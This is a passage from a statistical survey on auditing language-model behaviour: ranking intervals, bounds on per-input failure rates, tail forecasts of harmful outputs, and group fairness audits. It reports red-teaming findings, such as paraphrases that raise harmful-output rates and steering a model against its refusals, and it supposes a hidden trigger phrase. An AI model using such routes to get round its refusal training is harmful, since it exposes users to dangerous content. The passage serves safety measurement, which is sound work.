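Collections such as all weighted averages of $d$ measurements lie between this extreme and a finite list. An auditor might use these to check whether any combination of 40 behaviour scores has changed. Geometrically, each check is whether a vector of averages lies in a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat boundary. *Optimal dimension growth rates in the high dimensional Central Limit Theorems* (Choudhury and Das, 2026) studies how fast $d$ can grow before the normal approximation fails for some region in the collection. With bounded fourth moments, $d$ must grow more slowly than $\sqrt m$ for half-spaces and for balls. For arbitrary convex regions, the paper gives a limit of $m^{2/5}$ under a weaker moment condition. For a list of $L$ separate averages, $\log L$ can grow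 almost as fast as $m^{1/3}$. At $m=1{,}000$, these three expressions correspond to about 32 measurements, 16 measurements and 22,000 averages. These figures illustrate growth rates and are not safe limits.

Their counterexample for half-spaces is another version of the rare-behaviour problem. They add normal noise to a small contribution, spread equally over all $d$ measurements, from a rare event with probability $1/(1+d^2)$. Each measurement on its own looks almost normal, but in the equally weighted average of all $d$, the noise cancels exactly and only the rare event remains. If $d$ is about $\sqrt m$, the event is expected about once in $m$ inputs and has a 37% chance of never occurring. Allowing every weighted average therefore includes the combination that behaves worst, even if nobody would have thought to test it.

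The band for thresholds shows that an index set can be infinite without being too rich. Kernel distances, which compare two distributions of outputs, also take a supremum over infinitely many functions, but they limit how sharply those functions can vary.

### Simultaneous intervals for model rankings

Li and colleagues use the multiplier bootstrap to rank language models with data from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. They assume a Bradley–Terry model, in which each language model has a score for each type of task, and the probability that people prefer model $a$ to model $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores. They also assume that a few underlying abilities explain most of the differences between tasks, so votes on one task help estimate scores on the others.

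With 30 models, the rank of one model on one task depends on the signs of 29 score gaps, and a single wrong sign can make the rank wrong. For each vote and each gap, Li and colleagues calculate an *influence value*, which is roughly the effect of that vote on the estimated gap. These values correspond to $x_{i\ell}$ above. Each vote has one multiplier for all the gaps, and the largest scaled sum gives the cut-off for intervals around all 29 gaps.

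We can turn the intervals into ranks by counting. Suppose the intervals show that three models are better than a given model and 20 are worse, while the other six intervals include zero. If the intervals are correct, the model ranks between 4th and 10th, so it is in the top ten but may or may not be in the top five. All such statements are correct whenever every gap interval is, so they hold together with a probability of about 95%.

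The auditor has to decide in advance which rankings the guarantee should cover. One model on one task involves 29 gaps, one model on all ten tasks involves 290, and all models on all tasks involve 4,350. The corresponding Bonferroni cut-offs are 3.13, 3.76 and 4.39. The bootstrap cut-offs are typically lower because gaps that share a model or a set of votes have correlated errors.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 81,150 votes between the 30 most frequently compared models. They checked how often a random fifth of the votes was enough to certify that Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top ten for mathematics. Their method certified this in 22% of trials, while fitting each task separately never did. With all the votes, both methods always certified it, and the separate fits gave slightly narrower rank intervals, averaging 6.1 wide compared with 7.4. Sharing information between tasks therefore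 helps mainly when there are few votes per task.

The reported coverage of 100% in this test is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody knows the models' true ranks. Li and colleagues instead used the ranks from a separate fit of each task to all the votes, and a method that agrees with those ranks may share their errors. In a simulation with known ranks, 50 models and 50 tasks, coverage was also 100%, above the nominal 95%. The rank intervals averaged 36.7 ranks wide out of a possible 50, and the method correctly resolved top-ten membership in only 29% of cases. Such intervals are valid but often not very informative. Li and colleagues also produced their 200 trials per setting by resampling a set of completed runs, so the figures may be less precise than those from 200 independent trials.

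Public leaderboards have the same uncertainty, which the order of the models alone doesn't show. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 had possible ranks from 1 to 29. The top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each.

The guarantee also depends on the model of preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of Bradley–Terry scores can describe their votes. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) avoid assuming the Bradley–Terry model by defining scores directly from the preference probabilities, for example as a model's average probability of winning against the others. They report simultaneously valid intervals for these scores too.

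Li and colleagues' theory assumes that votes are independent and that the probability of showing each pair of models is fixed in advance. If one user casts many votes, a multiplier per user would be safer than one per vote. Evaluation platforms also often choose the next pair based on earlier votes. Sargent and colleagues point out that if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, ignoring the unequal probabilities that result can produce the wrong ranking even with unlimited data.

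## Bounding the whole distribution of per-input rates

An auditor may want to know how a behaviour is spread over inputs, for instance what share of inputs have a rate above 50%, or how high the rate is on the worst 1%. The obvious approach is to draw a histogram of the observed frequencies $\hat p_i$, but sampling noise makes that histogram wider than the distribution of the true rates $p_i$. Take the earlier example in which every input has a rate of exactly 10% and the auditor draws 10 samples from each. The true rates do not vary at all, but the observed frequencies have a standard deviation of

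$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{10}}\approx 9.5\text{ percentage points}.$$

About 35% of the inputs never show the behaviour and about 26% show it at least twice. An auditor who trusts the histogram would report that a quarter of the inputs have a rate of 20% or more, even though none do. Testing more inputs makes the histogram smoother but leaves it just as wide. Bootstrapping the inputs does not help either, because every resample has the same excess spread.

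The variance itself is easy to correct. By the law of total variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathbb E[p(1-p)]}{n},$$

and with at least two samples per input the auditor can estimate the last term by averaging $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)/(n-1)$ and subtract it. In the example this leaves zero on average, as it should. But many different distributions have the same mean and variance, and they can disagree about the share of inputs above a threshold.

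### What n samples per input can reveal

If the rates follow a distribution $G$, the probability that an input shows the behaviour exactly $c$ times in $n$ samples is

$$\int \binom nc p^c(1-p)^{n-c}\,dG(p).$$

The integrand is a polynomial in $p$ of degree $n$, so the counts depend on $G$ only through its first $n$ moments, $\mathbb E[p],\mathbb E[p^2],\dots,\mathbb E[p^n]$. With one sample per input, the auditor can learn the mean of $G$. With two, the auditor can also learn the variance, and so on. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the counts give no information about $G$ beyond these moments, even if the auditor tests infinitely many inputs.

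Two models can have different distributions of rates that three samples per input cannot tell apart. Suppose the rates in one model are spread evenly from 0 to 1, while in another, half the inputs have a rate of 21.1% and half have a rate of 78.9%. These distributions share their first three moments, so with three samples per input, both models give 0, 1, 2 and 3 occurrences with probability 1/4 each. Yet 10% of inputs have a rate above 90% in the first model and none do in the second. After 20 attempts per input, the behaviour has not appeared on 4.8% of inputs in the first model and 0.4% in the second. Taking a fourth sample per input would start to distinguish the models, but testing more inputs with three samples each would not.

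Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 answers per problem from Llama 3 models to measure how much this matters. They tested how well an evaluation with 16 answers per problem could determine the share of problems that a model would still fail after 1,000 attempts. To isolate the effect of $n$, they assumed that the auditor knew the distribution of the 16-answer counts exactly. The highest share consistent with those counts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and benchmark. With 64 answers per problem, the range on the mathematics benchmark MATH shrank to about 3%.

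The range can also shrink to a point. If the model shows the behaviour either always or never on each input, then $\mathbb E[p]=\mathbb E[p^2]$, which is possible only if every rate is 0 or 1. Singh and Singh found a milder case on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved one problem in 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem in more than 20%, so 64 samples were enough to isolate the hard one. They also built artificial examples that agree on several simple summaries of the hard problems but have very different ranges. An auditor therefore has to calculate the range from the full set of counts instead of using a rule of thumb.

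A common workaround is to assume that $G$ belongs to a family of distributions, usually the Beta family, fit it to the counts, and compute the missing moments from the fit. On three of the four data sets, this gave forecasts slightly above the range that Singh and Singh estimated from all 10,000 answers. On GSM8K, it understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85, because a Beta distribution cannot represent one isolated hard problem far from the rest.

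This assumes that the $n$ outputs on an input are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) warns that shared model state, temporary server problems or rate limits could make repeated outputs resemble each other. The counts would then vary more than binomial counts, and the auditor would mistake part of that variation for differences between inputs.

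### Keeping every distribution that fits

Since many distributions can fit the counts, an auditor can keep all of them and report the lowest and highest values of the target. Ignatiadis and Wager developed this approach, called *F-localization*, in *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis* (2019). For binomial counts, the idea goes back to Lord and Cressie in 1975. The usual alternative, estimating $G$ and putting an error bar around the result, gives estimates that are biased by an unknown amount. Ignatiadis and Wager point out that for some targets this bias shrinks so slowly that removing it could be impractical even in large samples.

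The method starts from the *tail counts*. Let $T_k$ be the share of inputs on which the behaviour occurs at least $k$ times in $n$ samples. For a candidate distribution $G$, the expected value of $T_k$ is

$$\mu_k(G)=\int P_k(p)\,dG(p),\qquad P_k(p)=\Pr\{\text{Bin}(n,p)\ge k\}.$$

The auditor keeps $G$ if $|T_k-\mu_k(G)|\le r_k$ for every $k$, where the tolerances $r_k$ come from a simultaneous band. The simplest choice is the DKW band, which uses the same tolerance for every $k$. The true distribution passes this test with probability at least 95%.

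To search the surviving candidates, the auditor divides the range from 0 to 1 into a fine grid $x_1,\dots,x_J$ and gives each grid point a weight $w_j\ge0$, with the weights summing to 1. The expected tail counts are then $\sum_j P_k(x_j)w_j$. If the target is the average of some function $h(p)$, such as 1 for rates above 50% and 0 otherwise, its value is $\sum_j h(x_j)w_j$. Everything is linear in the weights, so a standard linear program finds the lowest and highest values:

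$$\min_w\ \text{and}\ \max_w\ \sum_j h(x_j)w_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big|T_k-\sum_jP_k(x_j)w_j\Big|\le r_k\ \text{for all }k.$$

We can get a rough answer by hand from a single constraint. If we draw 1,000 inputs from a population in which every rate is 10% and sample each input 10 times, about 1.3% of the inputs will show the behaviour four or more times. The DKW tolerance is 4.3 points, so the expected share of inputs that do this is at most about 5.6% under any surviving candidate. An input with a rate of at least 50% shows the behaviour four or more times with probability at least 83%, so the share of inputs with rates that high is at most $5.6/83$, or about 6.7%. The linear program combines all ten constraints, so its limit is at least as low.

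One run of this method gives intervals for every target. The guarantee depends only on whether the true distribution is among the surviving candidates, because if it is, every interval contains its target's true value. An auditor can therefore look at the data before choosing which threshold to report.

This freedom makes the intervals wider than an auditor with only one question needs. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) contrasts F-localization with a second method from Ignatiadis and Wager, called AMARI (affine minimax Anderson–Rubin intervals), which covers one target chosen in advance. AMARI assigns a number to each possible count and averages these numbers over the inputs. It then uses a preliminary F-localization to bound the bias of that average and widens the interval to allow for it. Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh report in *Reasonable uncertainty*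 (2025) that AMARI intervals can be substantially shorter than F-localization intervals. AMARI's guarantee is weaker, however, because it is asymptotic and covers only the one target.

### Using each candidate's own variance

The width of the intervals depends on the tolerances. Ignatiadis and Wager left open how best to choose them, and Ye proposes an answer for audits on a fixed set of inputs.

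If the inputs stay the same, $T_k$ varies only because the outputs do. Input $i$ adds 1 to the tail count with probability $P_k(p_i)$, so

$$m\,\mathrm{Var}(T_k)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m P_k(p_i)\big(1-P_k(p_i)\big).$$

We call the right-hand side $V_k$. A method for freshly drawn inputs uses $\mu_k(1-\mu_k)$ instead, which also includes the variation in $P_k(p_i)$ between inputs. The difference is often large, because most inputs on real benchmarks have rates close to 0 or 1 and nearly always land on the same side of $k$. Ye fitted a distribution to the public collection that Singh and Singh used, this time including Gemma and Pythia models as well as Llama. With $n=128$, $V_k$ was typically about 6% of $\mu_k(1-\mu_k)$.

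The auditor cannot calculate $V_k$ from the data, since it depends on the unknown rates, and Ye shows that it has no unbiased estimate. But every candidate $G$ implies its own value, $V_k(G)=\int P_k(1-P_k)\,dG$. Ye's *variance-adaptive region* tests each candidate with the variance that would be correct if that candidate were the truth:

$$|T_k-\mu_k(G)|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2L\,V_k(G)}{m}}+\frac{L}{3m},\qquad L=\log\frac{2|K|}{\alpha},$$

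where $K$ is a set of values of $k$ that the auditor fixes beforehand, usually about 30 of them. The Wilson interval for a single rate uses the same idea.

The square root is concave, so tangent lines can bound it from above and the search remains a linear program. Ye also replaces the grid points with small cells and uses the highest and lowest values of $P_k$ and $h$ in each cell, so the guarantee holds even when the true rates fall between grid points.

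With 1,000 inputs and 31 values of $k$, the method's tolerance is 6.2 points when $V_k=0.25$, its largest possible value, and 0.24 points when $V_k=0$. The DKW tolerance is 4.3 points regardless of $V_k$. The method therefore gives a smaller tolerance than DKW only when $V_k$ is below about 0.12, and the improvement is largest when nearly all rates are close to 0 or 1. The DKW tolerance is also unproven on a fixed set of inputs, because the theorem behind it assumes identically distributed observations. Ye could prove it valid there only with a much larger constant.

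Ye proves that the variance-adaptive region has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for every $n$, every $m$ and every set of rates, simultaneously for all bounded functions $h$. The functions may depend on the data, but $K$ must not.

### How well the region performs

Ye simulated five distributions of rates, with 250, 1,000 or 4,000 inputs and 32, 128 or 512 samples per input. The main target was a smoothed share of inputs with non-zero rates,

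$$\theta_\delta=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\min(p_i/\delta,\,1),$$

which counts an input fully if its rate is at least $\delta$ and partially if it is lower. With three values of $\delta$ this made 135 combinations.

A bootstrap of the observed frequencies, which Ye calls the default in practice, had coverage clearly below 95% in 41 of the 135. It did worse when Ye drew samples from the public data on Llama, Gemma and Pythia models. For the model and benchmark with the worst coverage, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value in none of the trials at $n=32$, in 2% at $n=128$ and in 70% at $n=512$.

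The variance-adaptive intervals contained the true value in every trial, but most combinations had only 15 to 30 trials, and even 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a coverage of 88%. In a separate check with 100,000 draws per case, the true distribution fell outside the region in at most 0.2% of draws, well within the 5% allowed. The method is therefore valid but very conservative, and its intervals are wider than necessary.

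The table compares widths, and a ratio below 1 means that Ye's interval was narrower. Ye's alternative, the two-stage band, first bounds $V_k$ from the data and then uses fixed tolerances.

| Median width of Ye's interval relative to: | $n=32$ | $n=128$ | $n=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage band, simulations | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| AMARI for one target, simulations | 1.31 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| AMARI corrected for three targets, simulations | 1.18 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
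| AMARI for one target, real data | 1.41 | 1.29 | not run |
| AMARI corrected for three targets, real data | 1.24 | 1.12 | not run |

Before running the simulated comparisons in the table, Ye set a rule that the method would count as narrower only if the median ratio was at most 0.90 at both $n=128$ and $n=512$. The method failed that test against single-target AMARI. The rule did not cover the real data, on which Ye had already compared the two methods. On those data, AMARI's intervals were shorter even after a correction for three targets, and their coverage was close to or above 95%. If an asymptotic guarantee is enough, an auditor with one question and fewer than a few hundred samples per input would probably get a shorter interval from AMARI.

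The advantage also disappears for the population target, because Ye's interval then needs an extra allowance for the choice of inputs. This allowance made it about twice as wide as AMARI's at every $n$.

The method does better on some other targets. Ye applied it to 1,060 mathematics problems on which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, had produced 128 answers each. The interval for the share of problems that the model solves at least half the time was 57% to 65%, and for a version with further reinforcement learning it was 67% to 72%. Allowing for the error in both estimates, the improvement was between 1.5 and 15.6 points, while AMARI's interval for the same difference was −7 to 24 points, which includes zero. Few problems had close to 64 correct answers out of 128, so there was little doubt about whether the solve rate for most problems was above or below 50%.

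### The share of inputs with a rate above zero

The data can give a useful lower limit on $P(p>0)$, the share of inputs on which a model can ever show a behaviour, but almost never a useful upper limit.

If the behaviour occurs even once on an input, that input's rate is above zero. The share of inputs with at least one occurrence, $T_1$, is therefore a lower limit on $P(p>0)$ for the tested set. This limit holds with certainty, so it uses none of the 5% error allowance.

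The inputs on which the behaviour never occurred could all have rates of zero, or all have rates of one in a billion. With 128 samples each, the two cases produce the same data almost every time, yet $P(p>0)$ is 100% in the second. The upper limit of any interval that is valid in both cases must therefore nearly always be 100%. On Ye's mathematics problems, the interval for the first model was 89% to 100%, where 89% was the share of problems it had solved at least once.

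More samples raise the lower limit, sometimes by a lot. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around that training). They first generated one output per request by always choosing the most probable next word, then drew 10,000 random outputs per request.

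| Model | Requests with a harmful output, one output each | Requests with a harmful output, 10,000 outputs each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The numbers in the last column are still lower limits, and they would probably rise with 100,000 outputs. They are also very sensitive to scoring mistakes. If a judge model wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000 at random, about 63% of requests would have at least one "harmful" output after 10,000 samples, even if the model never produced a harmful output. $P(p>0)$ therefore describes the model and the judge together, and with this many samples the judge's rare errors could account for much of the total. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, but they do not correct for them in the table.

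A share with a threshold above zero, such as $P(p\ge0.01)$, avoids most of these problems, and so does the smoothed share $\theta_\delta$. Ye shows that the share of inputs on which the behaviour occurs within $1/\delta$ attempts (100 attempts for $\delta=0.01$) is always between $0.63\,\theta_\delta$ and $\theta_\delta$. The auditor can choose $\delta$ so that $1/\delta$ matches the number of attempts a determined user might make.

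Singh and Singh bound the expected share of inputs that still show no occurrence after a much larger number of attempts. If this share is $z$ after $n$ samples, it is between $z^{s/n}$ and $z$ after $s\ge n$ attempts. For $n=1$ this gives the bounds from the repeated-use example, and the general case follows by the same argument.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 inputs show no occurrence in 16 samples. The exact interval for $z$ is about 88% to 92%. After 1,000 attempts per input, the share of inputs that still show no occurrence could be from $0.88^{62.5}$, or about 0.03%, to 92%. Using all the counts would narrow this range, but the results for $n=16$ above suggest that it could still be very wide.

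### Bounds on the worst inputs

Sometimes the auditor wants to know how bad the worst 5% of inputs are, rather than what share of inputs exceeds a given threshold. This requires a bound on a *quantile*, in this case the 95th percentile, which is the score that 95% of inputs do not exceed.

A band for the whole distribution of scores gives limits for every quantile. With 1,000 inputs, the one-sided DKW band implies that the true share of scores below any value is at most 3.9 percentage points lower than the observed share. The true 95th percentile is therefore no higher than the observed 98.9th percentile. An auditor can average the limits over a range of quantiles to bound, for example, the mean score on the worst 10% of inputs.

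Snell, Zollo and colleagues developed such bounds for machine-learning systems in *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), and *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applied them to choosing prompts for language models. The auditor calculates an upper limit on the chosen measure of risk for each candidate prompt and rejects the prompts whose limit is too high. If there are many candidates, the auditor needs to correct the limits for the number of prompts, because otherwise the lowest limit may just be due to chance.

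The DKW band is poor at the extremes, where these measures matter most. With 1,000 inputs its margin is 3.9 percentage points, so it gives no limit on the 99th percentile, because 99 plus 3.9 is more than 100. Even if all 1,000 scores are 0, the band allows 3.9% of the population to have the maximum score of 1, so the limit for the mean of the worst 10% is 39%. An exact binomial calculation allows only about 0.3% of the population to have a non-zero score, which lowers that limit to 3%. For a single quantile, the auditor can also count down from the largest score. The fifth-largest of 1,000 scores is a valid 95% upper limit for the 99th percentile, because at least five scores will be at or above the true percentile about 97% of the time. To cover every quantile at once, a band that narrows towards the ends, such as the Berk–Jones band, is usually better than DKW.

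These limits apply to the distribution of whatever score the auditor observes. If the score is the toxicity of one output per input, that is probably the right distribution, since it is what users will encounter. If the score is an observed frequency $\hat p_i$, sampling noise distorts the quantiles, as it did the histogram. With every rate at 10% and 10 samples per input, the 95th percentile of the frequencies is 30%. To bound a quantile of the true rates, such as the 95th percentile, the auditor can use F-localization to find an upper limit on $P(p\ge t)$ for every threshold $t$ and then find the threshold at which that limit falls below 5%.

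### Inputs that nobody tested

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 inputs at random, runs each once and sees no failures. The exact interval for this case, described earlier, has an upper limit of 0.37% because it allows a 2.5% error on each side. An auditor who needs only an upper limit for the failure rate $\mu$ can allow the full 5% on that side, which gives

$$\mu\le 1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx0.30\%.$$

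A limit of 0.3% still allows 3,000 failures in a million requests. Because the limit is about $3/m$, lowering it to one in a million would take about three million inputs without a failure.

As before, running each input more often does not lower this limit. Even if 1,000 inputs produce no failure in 10,000 attempts each, the model could still fail every time on 0.3% of the population. The limit also requires that future inputs come from the same population, so it does not apply to an attacker who searches for inputs that cause failures.

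Repeated runs can still help show how the rates are distributed below the level at which failures are common. If a few tested inputs have rates of one in a thousand and many have rates of one in a million, some untested inputs may well have rates of one in ten. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) base a forecast on this intuition in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

They convert each rate to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$ and assume that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of inputs above $\psi$ is a straight line, $b-a\psi$. The motivation is a result from extreme value theory that the upper tails of many distributions have one of three shapes. One of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line. Let $q_N$ be the rate that one input in $N$ exceeds. Setting the share equal to $1/N$ gives $\psi=(\log N+b)/a$, and converting back to a rate gives

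$$-\log q_N = e^{-b/a}\,N^{-1/a}.$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and use $q_N$ to forecast the highest rate among $N$ new inputs.

For example, suppose one input in 100 has a rate above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a rate above $10^{-4}$. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third for every tenfold increase in $N$. The forecast is then that one input in 10,000 has a rate above about 0.2% and one in 100,000 has a rate above about 1.7%. If the second rate were $10^{-4.5}$ instead, the forecast for one in 100,000 would be 0.3%, so a modest error in the evaluation changes the forecast almost sixfold.

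Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without refusal training wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They mostly measured $p_i$ as the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the tested model's word probabilities without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest $p_i$ among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across up to 500,000 requests. They compared their forecasts with those from a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

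| Quantity forecast | Typical error, Gumbel method | Typical error, normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate among the new inputs | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of inputs above a threshold | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

These factors come from average errors on a logarithmic scale. The last row is for forecasts from 1,000 requests, and the middle row uses the probability of a keyword rather than a whole sentence. For the highest rate, 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that percentage and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety audit, and the Gumbel forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the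 normal fit.

The forecasts were more accurate when the rates were less extreme. Jones and colleagues also sampled real outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key ingredient. The forecast of the highest rate was typically within a factor of 1.5 of the true value, and in three quarters of cases it was correct about whether that rate would exceed 50%. Small ratios are easier to achieve when rates are high, since a forecast of 60% is off by only a factor of about 1.3 if the true rate is 80%.

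The forecasts come without error bars, which Jones and colleagues leave for later work. The forecasts also depend on the tested inputs being representative of the extreme tail. Suppose a hidden trigger phrase makes the model fail every time, and one request in 10,000 contains it. An evaluation with 1,000 requests would miss the phrase 90% of the time, and the ten highest rates among the other requests would not reveal it. The zero-failure limit of 0.3% would still be valid, because it does not depend on the shape of the tail.

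Measuring the small rates is itself expensive. If $p_i$ is one in 10,000, an auditor needs tens of thousands of ordinary samples to estimate it. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, and draw outputs from this unsafe version. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability of output $x$ under the original model and $\pi'(x)$ its probability under the altered one, the estimate is

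$$\hat p_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\frac{\pi(x_j)}{\pi'(x_j)}\,Y_{ij}.$$

The ratio gives little weight to harmful outputs that the original model would rarely produce. The estimate is unbiased if the altered model can produce every output that the original can. Angell and colleagues report that it matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor usually cannot use it on a commercial model.

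They used it to show how much a rate depends on wording. For each of 309 harmful requests, another model wrote 25 paraphrases without trying to make them more effective. One request had an estimated rate of about one in 8 million on Llama-3.1-8B, while its most harmful paraphrase had a rate of 28%. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates these gaps, but fresh samples confirmed the overall pattern. In a subset of 100 requests, 11% of the originals produced a harmful output within 100 attempts, compared with 61% of the worst paraphrases.

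Angell and colleagues then forecast the risk on unseen inputs. If a share $S(\tau)$ of inputs have a rate above $\tau$, then at least one of $N$ new inputs has a rate above $\tau$ with probability $1-(1-S(\tau))^N$. They estimated $S(\tau)$ from 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases and compared the forecast with the other 70%. A plot shows close agreement, but they give no numerical error. Unlike Jones and colleagues, they used the observed shares directly instead of fitting a tail, so they cannot forecast a rate above the highest one in the evaluation. Their test was also easier, because it had only about 2.3 times as many new inputs as old ones. If they split the paraphrases individually, as their description suggests, nearly every "unseen" input was a rewording of a request already in the evaluation.

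## Auditing groups of inputs

The distribution of per-input rates shows how many inputs have a high rate, but not what kind of inputs they are. An auditor usually wants to know whether failures are concentrated in a particular group, such as questions in one language or requests from one type of user. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method for checking many overlapping groups at once. It requires only the model's outputs on inputs that the developer did not use for training.

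Let $Y$ be the score on an input and $\theta$ a target. The *disparity* of a group $G$ is its mean score minus the target:

$$\epsilon(G)=\mathbb E[Y\mid G]-\theta.$$

The target can be a fixed number, such as a required accuracy of 90%, or the average over all inputs, which the auditor has to estimate from the same data. If the audit draws several outputs per input, the score can be the observed frequency $\hat p_i$. The noise in these frequencies distorts a histogram of rates, but it averages out in a group's mean. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026) point out in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* that an audit of this kind describes one fitted model rather than the process that generated its training data.

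### Certifying and flagging

An auditor *certifies* a group by claiming that its disparity is acceptable and *flags* it by claiming that the disparity exceeds some tolerance. Cherian and Candès attach different guarantees to the two claims. Certificates get a simultaneous guarantee, so with a probability of about 95% every one of them is correct. For flags, they control the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of flags that are false:

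$$\text{FDR}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\text{number of false flags}}{\max(\text{number of flags},\,1)}\right].$$

The weaker guarantee makes sense because wrongly certifying a group is worse than wrongly flagging one. If an auditor wrongly certifies a group, nobody investigates further and the people in that group bear the harm. A false flag leads to a follow-up test, which will probably clear the group.

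In return, the auditor can detect more real disparities. Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which takes a p-value for each group. This is the probability of an estimate at least as high as the observed one if the disparity were exactly at the tolerance. The procedure sorts the p-values of all $L$ groups, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/L$, and flags the $k$ groups with the smallest p-values. With 50 groups and $\alpha=10\%$, Bonferroni flags a group only if its p-value is at most 0.2%, which means an estimate at least 2.88 standard errors above the tolerance. If Benjamini–Hochberg flags ten groups, each needs a p-value of at most 2%, which means an estimate at least 2.05 standard errors above it.

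The 10% is an average over repeated audits, and it does not mean that each flag has a 90% chance of being correct. Overlapping groups can also make the share of false flags misleadingly low. Suppose one real problem with young users produces 18 flags on overlapping groups, and two unrelated flags are false. Only 10% of the flags are false, but two of the three distinct findings are wrong.

### Bounds for every group

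Suppose the score is 1 for a correct answer, so the auditor needs a lower limit on each group's accuracy. Let $\hat\epsilon(G)$ be the observed disparity, $w(G)$ the group's share of the population and $\hat w(G)$ its share of the test set. The obvious approach is to estimate the 95th percentile of

$$\sup_G\{\hat\epsilon(G)-\epsilon(G)\}$$

and subtract it from every observed disparity.

This method fails on small groups. In a large collection, some groups contain a single test input. If the true accuracy of such a group is 50%, its observed accuracy is either 0% or 100%, which is wrong by 50 points however large the test set is. The bootstrap does not detect this error, because in any resample that includes the group, the group contains only copies of its one input and its observed accuracy never changes. Even if the auditor knew the right percentile, subtracting it from every group would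 give the largest groups the margin that the smallest ones need.

Cherian and Candès therefore weight each deviation by the group's frequency, in the population and in the test set:

$$\sup_G\ w(G)\,\hat w(G)\,\big(\hat\epsilon(G)-\epsilon(G)\big).$$

The standard error of a group's mean is about $\sigma/\sqrt{m\,w}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. After weighting, this becomes $\sigma w^{3/2}/\sqrt m$, which goes to zero as the group gets smaller. Tiny groups then hardly affect the maximum, and the bootstrap works:

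1. Draw $m$ inputs from the test set with replacement.
2. Recalculate each group's disparity $\epsilon^*(G)$ and share $w^*(G)$.
3. Record the largest value of $\hat w(G)\,w^*(G)\,(\epsilon^*(G)-\hat\epsilon(G))$.
4. Repeat this, for example 500 times, and let $t^*$ be the 95th percentile of the recorded values.
5. Report the lower limit $\hat\epsilon(G)-t^*/\hat w(G)^2$ for every group.

These limits are valid, but dividing by $\hat w(G)^2$ makes them too wide to be useful except for the largest groups. A group with 10% of the inputs has a margin 100 times as wide as the margin for the whole test set, although its standard error is only about 3.2 times as large.

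The repair is to divide each weighted deviation by a scale factor before taking the maximum. A factor proportional to $w^{3/2}$ cancels the weighting and puts the deviations back in units of standard errors. On its own it would also bring back the problem with tiny groups, so Cherian and Candès set a minimum group size $p_*$. In the version they recommend, the factor and the new limit are

$$\hat s(G)=\hat\sigma\,\max\{\hat w(G),\,p_*\}^{3/2},\qquad \hat\epsilon(G)-t^*\,\frac{\hat s(G)}{\hat w(G)^2},$$

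where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores and $t^*$ now comes from the rescaled deviations. The auditor can partly replace $\hat\sigma$ with each group's own standard deviation, but Cherian and Candès found that this can harm coverage in small samples.

The table shows approximate margins for 4,000 inputs, an accuracy of 90% in every group, and 1,275 groups with a minimum size of 1%. The weighted margins are lower bounds. The rescaled margins use the Bonferroni cut-off, so the bootstrap should usually give narrower ones when groups overlap.

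| Group's share of inputs | One group on its own | Weighted | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 50% | 1.1 points | 3.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 20% | 1.7 points | 20 points | 4.2 points |
| 10% | 2.5 points | 78 points | 5.9 points |
| 1% | 7.8 points | over 100 points | 19 points |

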